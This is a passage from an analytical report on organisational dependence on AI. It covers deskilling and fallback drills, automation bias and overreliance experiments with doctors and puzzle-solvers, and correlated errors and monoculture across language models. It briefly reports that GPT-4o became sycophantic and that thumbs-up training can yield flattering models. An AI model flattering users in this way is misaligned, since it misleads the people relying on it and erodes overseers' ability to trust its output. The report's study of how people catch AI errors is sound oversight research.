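A fallback that relies on people works only as well as their skills allow. The best-known evidence that these skills can fade comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used the tool for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

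Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The speed of the change is more striking because all 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. But the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled between the two periods, so the doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier. The study also didn't assign anyone at random to become used to the tool.

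If the result holds up, a hospital estimating its fallback has to measure how well its doctors perform without the tool now. A manager who switched off a faulty tool and relied on the doctors' record from before it arrived would expect a detection rate of 28.4% but get 22.4%. As a result, about a fifth of the patients with a detectable adenoma would be missed.

Unlike the Polish study, experiments published in 2026 assigned people at random. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools, and gave a random half of them access to an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap reflects skills that people never acquired, which matters most for the next generation of staff. Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,200 people and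 found that, after about ten minutes of AI help, people did worse on their own and gave up sooner. Ten minutes is surely too short for a skill to decay, so the help probably made people less willing to make an effort.

However, Wu cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working at their new, faster pace when it went down. This may be because the assistant suggested replies, so the agents saw hundreds of good examples and could learn from them, whereas a tool that points at growths saves the doctor from having to search. If so, somebody has to test people without the tool, because how much they use it won't predict whether they can manage without it.

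### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months to phase them out. At the time, Claude was the only leading AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

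Finding another model was quick. Within hours of the order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the classified networks. The remaining time was presumably for redoing the work built around Claude: connecting the new model to military software, testing it, rewriting instructions and retraining staff. Contractors would also have to remove Claude from their military work.

Six months was a deadline, not a measured replacement time, and the lawsuits that followed make it a poor guide to how long an uncontested replacement would take. It does show how quickly officials thought they could realistically replace a deeply integrated system that they badly wanted to remove. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o in about two days. If the Pentagon had been removing Claude because of a subtle fault, and had kept using it until the deadline, the replacement period alone would have been about 90 times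 as long. But the Pentagon could have switched off the most dangerous uses at once, and presumably would have.

### Why outages understate dependence

Most outages end before anyone needs a fallback. When a service comes back after three or four hours, people can do something else and catch up later, as the traders appear to have done. These outages test how long people can wait, so a firm could get through many of them without learning whether it could work for a month without AI. If a system stays down for longer, the harm can rise steeply once the backlog exceeds what staff can clear.

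Other models usually keep working during an outage at one company, so the effects also depend on how easily its customers can switch. The outage doesn't show how they would manage without any AI, which makes it a suitable test for the effects of a fault in one model but not of a flaw that the substitutes share.

Studies of outages can also overstate how disruptive a planned replacement would be. Outages come without warning, so a planned replacement should go more smoothly, and a regulator who ordered one could let low-risk uses continue for a while. Researchers have studied programmers and traders largely because their work leaves public records. Hospitals leave none that outsiders can see, so there is hardly any evidence either way for the places where a failure would be most serious.

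The biggest limitation of studying outages is that they give no evidence about how long a subtle fault would go unnoticed, because everyone knows about an outage within minutes.

### What a fallback drill should measure

Organisations can test how they would cope without an AI system before an accident happens. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a piece of work and checking whether employees can finish the same task another way, without requesting new access, rebuilding their instructions to the AI or waiting for engineers. This catches expired passwords and missing permissions that could make a fallback fail. Organisations can also use these drills to measure much more than whether the switch works.

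Take again the hospital that uses AI to pick out urgent scans, where no scan should wait more than four hours and radiologists can start sorting by hand within two. Suppose that 40 scans arrive every hour, but the radiologists can sort only 25:

| Time since the AI stopped | Scans waiting | Wait for a scan that arrives now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80 | 3.2 hours |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | 100 | 4 hours |
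| 8 hours | 170 | 6.8 hours |

The hospital exceeds its own limit after three hours and twenty minutes, even though the fallback started on time. Neither the 34-minute ChatGPT failure nor a one-hour drill would have exposed this. A drill should therefore run long enough for a queue to build up, and record how much work the fallback gets through as well as how soon it starts.

The drill should also record how accurate the radiologists' readings were and who did them. To measure accuracy, the hospital could mix in old scans with known diagnoses and compare the radiologists' mistakes with the AI's usual ones, which would catch the kind of decline the Polish doctors showed. Who did the readings matters because if two retired radiologists came in specially, the drill tested a fallback the hospital can't count on having next year.

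For critical work, a full withdrawal may be too dangerous to rehearse. The Polish centres happened to use a safer arrangement, in which AI was available on some days and not on others. Choosing the days at random would let a hospital continuously compare results with and without AI, and would keep the staff in practice. But on the days without AI, patients would lose whatever benefit the tool brings. One such day a month might be reasonable where that benefit is modest, but probably not where the tool prevents deaths.

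Rehearsing the discovery of a subtle fault requires a different exercise. Managers would leave the AI running and announce that its output had been unreliable for the past two months. Staff would then have to stop using it, find every decision it had influenced and work out which to review first, while doing the current work by hand. The hospital's capacity of 25 scans an hour would have to cover the old scans as well as the new ones. The exercise would measure how many of the affected decisions staff could trace and how many days they took to review the most dangerous ones.

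## Do people notice when an AI they rely on is wrong?

In several experiments where researchers gave people wrong answers, people followed more than half of those answers, even when they had the information to reject them. Developers can estimate a model's error rate by testing the model alone, but measuring the share of errors that users miss requires experiments like these. Multiplying the error rate by that share gives the share of outputs that are wrong and uncaught, which is one of the four quantities in the harm calculation.

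### Omission and commission

Research on the problem began in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The volunteers were 80 students, half in each group, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The researchers told everyone that the instruments were completely reliable, and warned the computer group that the computer was highly reliable but not infallible.

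When the instruments showed a problem but the computer gave no prompt, students with the computer missed 41% of the events, while those who had only the instruments missed 3%. Failing to act because the system gave no warning is an *error of omission*. When the computer recommended something that the instruments showed to be wrong, the students did it anyway about 65% of the time. Following bad advice like this is an *error of commission*.

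Language models can cause both kinds of error. A model that recommends the wrong drug can lead to an error of commission, and one that leaves an allergy out of its summary of a patient's notes can lead to an error of omission. The students made fewer errors of omission, but they had the instruments in front of them. To notice the missing allergy, a doctor would have to read the original notes, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

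Experienced pilots also followed false prompts. In simulated flights, the alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

That mismatch is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how carefully they check AI. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, quotes one who would "never simply adopt" an AI's answer. Most of the trainees had seen language models make things up, and only three acknowledged a time when they were at risk of being strongly influenced. The trainees may well be careful, but the pilots also thought they needed more evidence than they used.

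*Automation bias* covers two kinds of error. People follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or they overlook signs of a problem because the system didn't flag one. Skitka and colleagues suggest that this happens because people want to save effort, slack off when they share a task with a computer much as they do with other people, and treat the computer as an authority. *Complacency* is a failure to keep monitoring the system. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Many AI users work in these conditions, including the Danish workers who used the time that chatbots saved them for other tasks.

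### Why reliable systems get less checking

Parasuraman and Riley wrote in 1997 that how well people monitor a system depends partly on its reliability and consistency, their workload, and how clearly the system displays its state. Reliability can make monitoring worse because almost every check of a reliable system finds no error, so checking comes to seem pointless. People also get less practice at recognising its mistakes.

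A more reliable system can still let fewer errors through, because it makes fewer. The danger comes when a system that people have learned to trust develops a fault, as in this example with invented numbers:

| | Mediocre system | Good system | Good system with a new fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Errors that users catch | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Answers wrong and uncaught | 1% | 0.4% | 4% |

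The fault makes the good system as inaccurate as the mediocre one, but its users still check as little as they did before, so four times as many errors get through. They would presumably check more after noticing a few mistakes, but they notice few when the fault is subtle. An organisation that measured how well its staff caught errors when it first bought the system, while they were still suspicious of it, would therefore overestimate how well they catch errors later.

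According to a NASA presentation on automation failures, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the system works and greater problems when it fails. This is a concern with AI agents because people now give them tasks that would take a person a whole day.

### Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its capabilities, for example by accepting an incorrect output. They describe several measures that researchers have used:

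- *Agreement* is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. Agreement with wrong advice is the version that matters most for safety.
- *Switch fraction* is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. Unlike agreement, it doesn't count people who would have given the same answer anyway.
- *Weight of advice* measures how far people move towards the AI's answer when the answer is a number. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.
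- *Appropriate reliance* means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Measuring appropriate reliance takes two numbers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often people adopt the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. A perfect user would score 100% on both, while someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

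Overall agreement can hide this difference completely. Suppose that two groups each receive 100 answers from an AI, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 78 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong answers followed | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Overall agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 90% | 20% |

Group B could get these results by rejecting every fifth answer without reading it. A bank that knew only how often its staff overrule an AI could not tell which group its staff resembled. To find out, it would need a sample of cases with known correct answers.

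These measures suit yes-or-no questions better than most of what people ask language models to do. A lawyer may accept the structure of a model's draft contract, rewrite half the clauses and miss one bad definition. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a model's text stays in the final version and whether people open the sources it cites. Neither measure would show that the lawyer had missed the definition, but a lawyer who kept the whole draft and opened none of the sources probably didn't check it.

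### Experiments on doctors

Chanda and colleagues tested CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong at first and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time.

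The second figure seems to imply that doctors catch about two-thirds of errors, but it leaves out the cases in which both the doctor and CORA were wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions:

| What the doctor did when CORA was wrong | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Started out right and kept the right answer | 31 |
| Started out right and gave up the right answer | 17 |
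| Started out wrong and stayed wrong | 44 |

CORA's errors ended in a wrong answer 66% of the time, but in most of those cases the doctor had been wrong before seeing its advice. The errors made things worse than having no AI in only 17 of the 92 cases, or 18%. The comparison with a working AI gives a figure in between, because good advice would have corrected some of the 44 doctors who started out wrong. If it had corrected them at the usual rate of 64%, about 28 more doctors would have been right. Added to the 17, that makes about 45 wrong answers due to the errors, or half of the 92 cases. An overseer who wants to estimate the harm from a new fault should use this last comparison, since the alternative to a faulty model is usually the same model without the fault.

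*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

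| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages cover all six cases, including three without planted errors, which dilutes the effect. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given flawed advice got about 62% of the other three right, compared with 90.5% for the control group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all. The others couldn't follow bad advice they hadn't seen, which dilutes the effect further. The trial's scores don't show what share of the errors doctors caught, because a doctor who ignored the advice could get the same score as one who read and rejected it.

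### Puzzles, code and legal briefs

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 238 people could consult ChatGPT and 121 could not. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer about half the time, with a short explanation.

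People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without it solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71% when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

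The 80% figure overstates how far the chatbot misled people, because many would have chosen the same tempting answer on their own. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a fairer measure of the harm. But people who have already chosen the tempting answer have even less reason to reconsider it when the AI gives the same answer. A model that makes the same mistakes its users naturally make would be particularly hard for them to check.

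Programmers have an advantage over people solving puzzles, because they can run the code. All the programmers interviewed for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) said they combine checks on AI-written code, most often reading it and then testing it. Many asked for code in small pieces so that they could review each one. A test can catch an error that everyone missed when reading, but only if someone thought to test for it. Almost all the programmers said that AI makes some kinds of mistakes that people don't, so experience with colleagues' errors may not prepare a reviewer for them. Like the pilots' questionnaire, the interviews rely on what people say they do, and without planted errors they can't measure how many faults programmers miss.

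People may skip even a quick, simple check. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. Anyone with a legal database could have found within minutes that the cases didn't exist. We can't infer from one incident how often lawyers skip such checks.

### What reduces overreliance

The evidence that explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes is disappointing, even though seeing the AI's reasons should make bad ones easier to spot. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.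 The review also reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. An explanation might help if it makes the output easier to check, but people might also believe the explanation without checking it.

Citations should make checking easier, and CORA's were informative. It was right 92.9% of the time when doctors judged that at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% otherwise. But a source that seemed to support a wrong answer also made that answer more persuasive. Doctors who had started out right resisted a wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought no source supported it, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought one did. This gap is hard to dismiss, although the numbers are small and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so some may have read a source generously because they already found the answer convincing.

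*Confidence displays* warn people when an answer is likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues think these displays could help people decide when to rely on a model, and cite experiments in which the displays changed how much people overrelied. But current language models can't reliably estimate their own uncertainty, and too many false warnings would make people ignore the displays. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation, and that these alarms often occur because designers forget how rare the problem is. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and displays a warning on nine of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. That makes 108 warnings, of which 99 are false. A user who checked the first ten warnings might well find no errors and stop checking.

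*Forced reflection* makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 by making people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although people liked them less. All of CORA's users had to decide first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong, so deciding first is not enough. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest milder friction, such as an extra click. Friction that made people reject more advice, good or bad, would reduce agreement without helping them tell the two apart, so a test has to measure both how often people agree with the AI and how well they distinguish good advice from bad.

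Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to adopt. The doctors in the Pakistan trial had 20 hours of it and still did much worse with flawed advice. Training may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that training doesn't address all the causes, and that the word "over-reliance" can itself mislead. If software that marks suspicious areas on a scan usually marks tumours, a scan without marks is more likely to be healthy, and a doctor is right to consider that. A doctor who then misses an unmarked tumour may have used imperfect evidence reasonably, and a course on the dangers of trusting computers wouldn't necessarily help.

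*Rewards with feedback* had a larger measured effect. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others, and followed slightly more of its right answers. They were therefore better at telling the two apart, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

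Immediate feedback is also the hardest remedy to apply to a subtle fault, because somebody has to know the right answer. An organisation could get around this by occasionally planting errors in the AI's output, telling staff afterwards whether they caught them, and removing any missed errors before they do harm. It could also use the planted errors to measure the share that staff catch. But these errors wouldn't resemble every possible fault, and staff might learn to look only for the kinds they had seen.

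### From the laboratory to the workplace

Wrong advice did much more harm in some experiments than in others. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the worst results, from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

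*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much more reassuring result from a pathology trial. The trial used a real AI model that made its own mistakes. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted only 12 in which a pathologist's diagnosis got worse because they adopted the model's error.

| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | What happened when it was wrong |
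|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave's first experiment | About 50% | People followed 80% of the wrong answers they saw |
| Mammograms in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 30%, after the first ten | Accuracy fell to between 20% and 46%, depending on experience |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | Doctors gave up a right answer in 18% of cases |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 2.3% | Pathologists adopted a harmful error in about 10% of cases |

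People seem to do better when errors are rare, although research on monitoring would predict the opposite. The comparison can't settle whether this is true, because the tasks, people and measures all differ. Researchers who plant errors also choose ones that are likely to tempt people, while a model's natural mistakes may include many that an expert would see at once. The pathology trial may be the better guide to a training fault that produces occasional odd mistakes, while the planted errors are closer to tampering by somebody who wants the errors to go unnoticed.

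People may notice an AI's errors more or less often at work than in an experiment. A doctor has a real patient to worry about, colleagues to ask and perhaps a second appointment at which to correct a mistake, but also less time for each decision and months of experience of the AI being right. Time pressure made people less accurate in Shaw and Nave's experiment. With 30 seconds for each puzzle, regular users of the chatbot solved 12% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, compared with 20% when there was no time limit.

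There is little direct evidence from real work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for some in a trial with real patients, comparing the notes of doctors who had help from the chatbot with those of doctors who didn't. The researchers found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and took this as evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. The notes could also have matched because the chatbot mostly agreed with the doctors or because the doctors ignored it, and the analysis doesn't show what they did when it was wrong.

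The harm calculation for a hospital or bank therefore can't rely on a single percentage from these experiments. If 2% of a model's answers are wrong and users miss between 10% and 80% of the errors, then between 0.2% and 1.6% of answers are wrong and go unnoticed, and the estimated harm varies by a factor of eight. Testing an organisation's own staff on planted errors would narrow this range far more than another experiment on people from outside it.

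### When following the AI makes sense

Shaw and Nave call following an AI without checking it "cognitive surrender", but say that it is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is better than you can be the best policy. CORA, for example, was right in 87.5% of the decisions, while the doctors who used it were right in 82.6%. They would have done better on average if they had always followed it, because in trying to catch its errors they lost more right answers than they gained. *AI Consilium* describes trials with a similar result, in which doctors with GPT-4 didn't automatically do better than GPT-4 alone.

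Checking also takes time. It is worth doing only if

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × damage avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $5 of someone's time, catches 80% of errors and avoids $200 of damage each time it catches one. If one answer in 20 is wrong, the average check avoids $8 of damage, which is more than it costs. If one in 200 is wrong, it avoids only 80 cents, so a sensible person would stop checking as the AI improved.

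This reasoning is sound for ordinary errors but has two weaknesses for subtle faults. The user may bear little of the damage, as when a clerk approves a wrong loan decision. The user also has to estimate the chance of an error from experience, and a new fault makes that experience out of date. If a silent fault made CORA wrong 40% of the time, a doctor who always followed it would be right in 60% of cases, well below the 70.8% that doctors managed alone.

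Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance becomes more necessary as models become more capable, because their remaining errors become more convincing and harder to detect. They acknowledge that there is little evidence of widespread harm so far and attribute this partly to the lack of good measures, but evidence would also be scarce if the harm were rare.

Better models could still reduce the total harm from ordinary errors. If the error rate falls to a tenth while the share of errors that people miss rises from 20% to 80%, uncaught errors fall by 60%. Measurement matters more for a fault that appears suddenly in a good model, because the error rate then rises while people are still missing 80% of errors. The experiments may also understate how much people miss now. The doctors in Pakistan and the people solving puzzles used versions of GPT-4o, and CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout,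 all far behind today's best models. People who use newer models have had more reason to stop checking, but researchers would have to repeat the experiments to find out how many have stopped.

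## What changes when many organisations rely on the same model?

When many organisations rely on the same model, one mistake can affect all of them at once. They then can't cover for each other, and comparing their results won't reveal the mistake. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail together.

### Why shared mistakes don't average out

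Suppose that each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance every month of losing its AI to a fault. If the faults are independent, about ten hospitals lose their AI in a typical month, and in more than 99% of months the number is between 3 and 20. Neighbouring hospitals can take the urgent patients from those affected. If all 1,000 use one model, and every failure comes from a fault in that model, the average is still ten hospitals a month, but no hospital loses its AI in 99 months out of 100, and all of them lose it in the other month. No hospital then has spare capacity to take another's patients.

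Errors of judgement behave similarly. Suppose that 1,000 banks use AI to estimate how many borrowers will default, and that a typical estimate is 5 percentage points too high or too low. The typical error in the average of all their estimates is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ is one bank's typical error, n is the number of banks, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical). With unrelated errors, the average is off by only 0.16 points. With identical errors, it is off by the full 5. At a correlation of 0.3 it is off by 2.7, and adding another million banks would barely reduce that.

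Errors cancel out only when they are in opposite directions. A thousand wrong drug doses harm a thousand patients, whether or not the errors have a common cause. But a common cause can increase three of the quantities in the harm calculation. Each error does more damage when no other organisation can cover for the one that made it. More errors go unnoticed if the second opinion comes from the same model. Finding the fault and replacing the system can also take longer, because there is no unaffected organisation to compare with and everybody needs the replacement at once.

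### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

In farming, a monoculture is a single crop variety grown so widely that one disease can wipe out a region's harvest. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or algorithms with shared components. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that this can do harm even without a shock comparable to a crop disease.

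In their model, two firms hire from the same candidates, and each can use its own judgement or a shared algorithm. In an example with invented numbers, each firm hires one of three candidates, two good and one weak, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first.

| Where the weak candidate ends up in the ranking | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own judgement | 10% | 40% | 50% |
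| Shared algorithm | 2% | 37% | 61% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them gets the weak candidate 39% of the time. If both use their own judgement, the first firm hires the weak candidate 10% of the time. Otherwise, the second firm has to choose between the weak candidate and one good one, and it picks the weak one 30% of the time (the 10%, plus half of the 40%). So one of the firms gets the weak candidate 10% + 90% × 30% = 37% of the time.

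The algorithm is more accurate than either firm, but the firms do worse when both use it, because the second firm gets no independent assessment. Neither has a reason to stop, since each lowers its own risk of a weak hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

The loss in this example is small, and that may be typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

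Average results can hide the fact that some people get bad results from every decision-maker. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) calls the extent to which this happens *outcome homogenization*, and tests whether shared components make it worse. Sharing training data reliably made it worse, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Results for sharing a foundation model were mixed, and depended on how developers had adapted the model to each task. Two banks that build on the same model could therefore make fairly different mistakes if they adapt it differently.

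### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by the company Hugging Face. It leaves out questions that either model got right, because two good models agree most of the time just by being right.

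| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if models chose at random | 33% | 13% |

People who write exam questions include wrong answers that look right, so even two models with nothing in common would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random. This extra agreement therefore doesn't prove that the models share a flaw, but the harm is the same if they make the same mistake for separate reasons.

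When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often in their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no publicly stated link between them.

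*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found even more agreement in a specialised field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, though weak models outvoting strong ones could also explain part of it.

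*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how much independent information a panel of nine models provides. The models' errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.391. The panel was therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent models, using the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of models. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of the 51 may be mistakes in the human labels rather than in the models' answers.

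How often every model fails also depends on the format of the test. In 2024, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* found 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, out of more than 12,000 in a test called MMLU-Pro. By 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a study of 67 models, found almost no such questions in MMLU-Pro. Better models explain some of the change, and a larger group is also more likely to include a lucky guess. But when models had to write their own answers to hard problems, there were again some that every model got wrong. This happened even with science questions that at least one model had answered correctly when they were multiple choice. Most real work has no list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every available model would fail.

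### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers estimate how much protection a backup gives with the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures have a cause that also disables the other component, and that the rest are independent. If each component fails with probability p,

chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose two models are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent (β = 0), both are wrong on 0.01% of answers, or 100 in a million. If 60% of their errors share a cause (β = 0.6), both are wrong on about 0.6% of answers, or 6,000 in a million. An organisation that assumed independence in the second case would underestimate joint failures by a factor of 60.

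Nobody has measured β for language models in ordinary work, but researchers have measured correlations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for using them. When two models have the same error rate, it is p² + ρp(1 − p). For rare errors, this gives almost the same result as the beta-factor model with β equal to ρ. With an error rate of 1%:

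| Correlation | Source | Both wrong | First model's errors that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.26 | Gorbett and colleagues, different model families | 0.27% | 73% |
| 0.36 | Gorbett and colleagues, same model family | 0.37% | 63% |
| 0.39 | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.40% | 60% |
| 0.60 | The example above | 0.60% | 40% |

The measured correlations are a rough guide at best, because they come from tests with error rates much higher than 1%, and the two from Gorbett and colleagues describe simple classifiers that take the models' internal activity as input. Still, they suggest that a second model would avoid well over half of the first one's errors. That is useful, but far below the 99% expected if the two models' errors were independent.

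Better models make more similar mistakes, but they can still be wrong together less often because they make fewer mistakes overall. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1% while the correlation between two models' errors doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance that both are wrong falls from 3.7% to 0.6%, even though the second model catches a smaller share of the first one's errors.

Organisations usually don't know the right answers in their own work, so they can't calculate these figures directly. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and an organisation can tell this without knowing which claim is true. In their example, both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in six of those pairs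 they also accept the true one. The method reveals those six but misses the other four, because models that consistently hold the same wrong view look the same as models that agree on the truth. It would also miss a slanted model that never contradicted itself.

### A second model as a fallback

A second model can be a good fallback for an outage because it only has to be running. Mainly, it must not rely on the same data centre or cloud, and it must be able to handle the load if everyone switches to it. After the September 2026 outage, it was unclear whether a second model could handle that load.

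A competitor's model may be a poor fallback if it shares the original model's flaw. Suppose a lender discovers after ten days that its model undervalues the income of self-employed applicants, and switches to a competitor's model. The new model learned from similar data and makes 60% of the same errors. Nobody notices until day 60, because everyone believes the switch solved the problem. The total harm equals 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 40 days of the original fault, four times the 10 days the lender expects.

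The protection a second model gives depends on the cause of the fault. If somebody tampers with one company's model files, another company's model is probably unaffected. A flaw caused by a training method both companies use is more likely to appear in both models. For instance, several companies that trained on thumbs-up ratings could all end up with a flattering model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A person or a set of fixed rules is the safer fallback for that kind of flaw.

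More accurate models tend to share more of their errors, which complicates the Financial Stability Board's suggestion of using price and performance to judge how easily one AI service could replace another. The two services with the highest scores would look like the best substitutes, but they may also make many of the same errors.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the market share of the largest few providers. The *Herfindahl index* is the sum of the squares of every provider's percentage share. A single provider with the whole market scores 10,000, and ten equal providers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized providers that would be just as concentrated. The index requires more data but gives much more information about how the market is divided. For example, the top three model providers in the 2024 British survey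 had 44% of the market, measured by number of mentions, which is consistent with an index anywhere from about 650 to 1,900.

Both measures depend on what the analyst counts. Suppose that ten AI products each have a tenth of the market. Six of them run on the same base model, and eight use the same cloud company:

| What the analyst counts | Shares | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal providers |
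|---|---|---|---|
| Brands | Ten at 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
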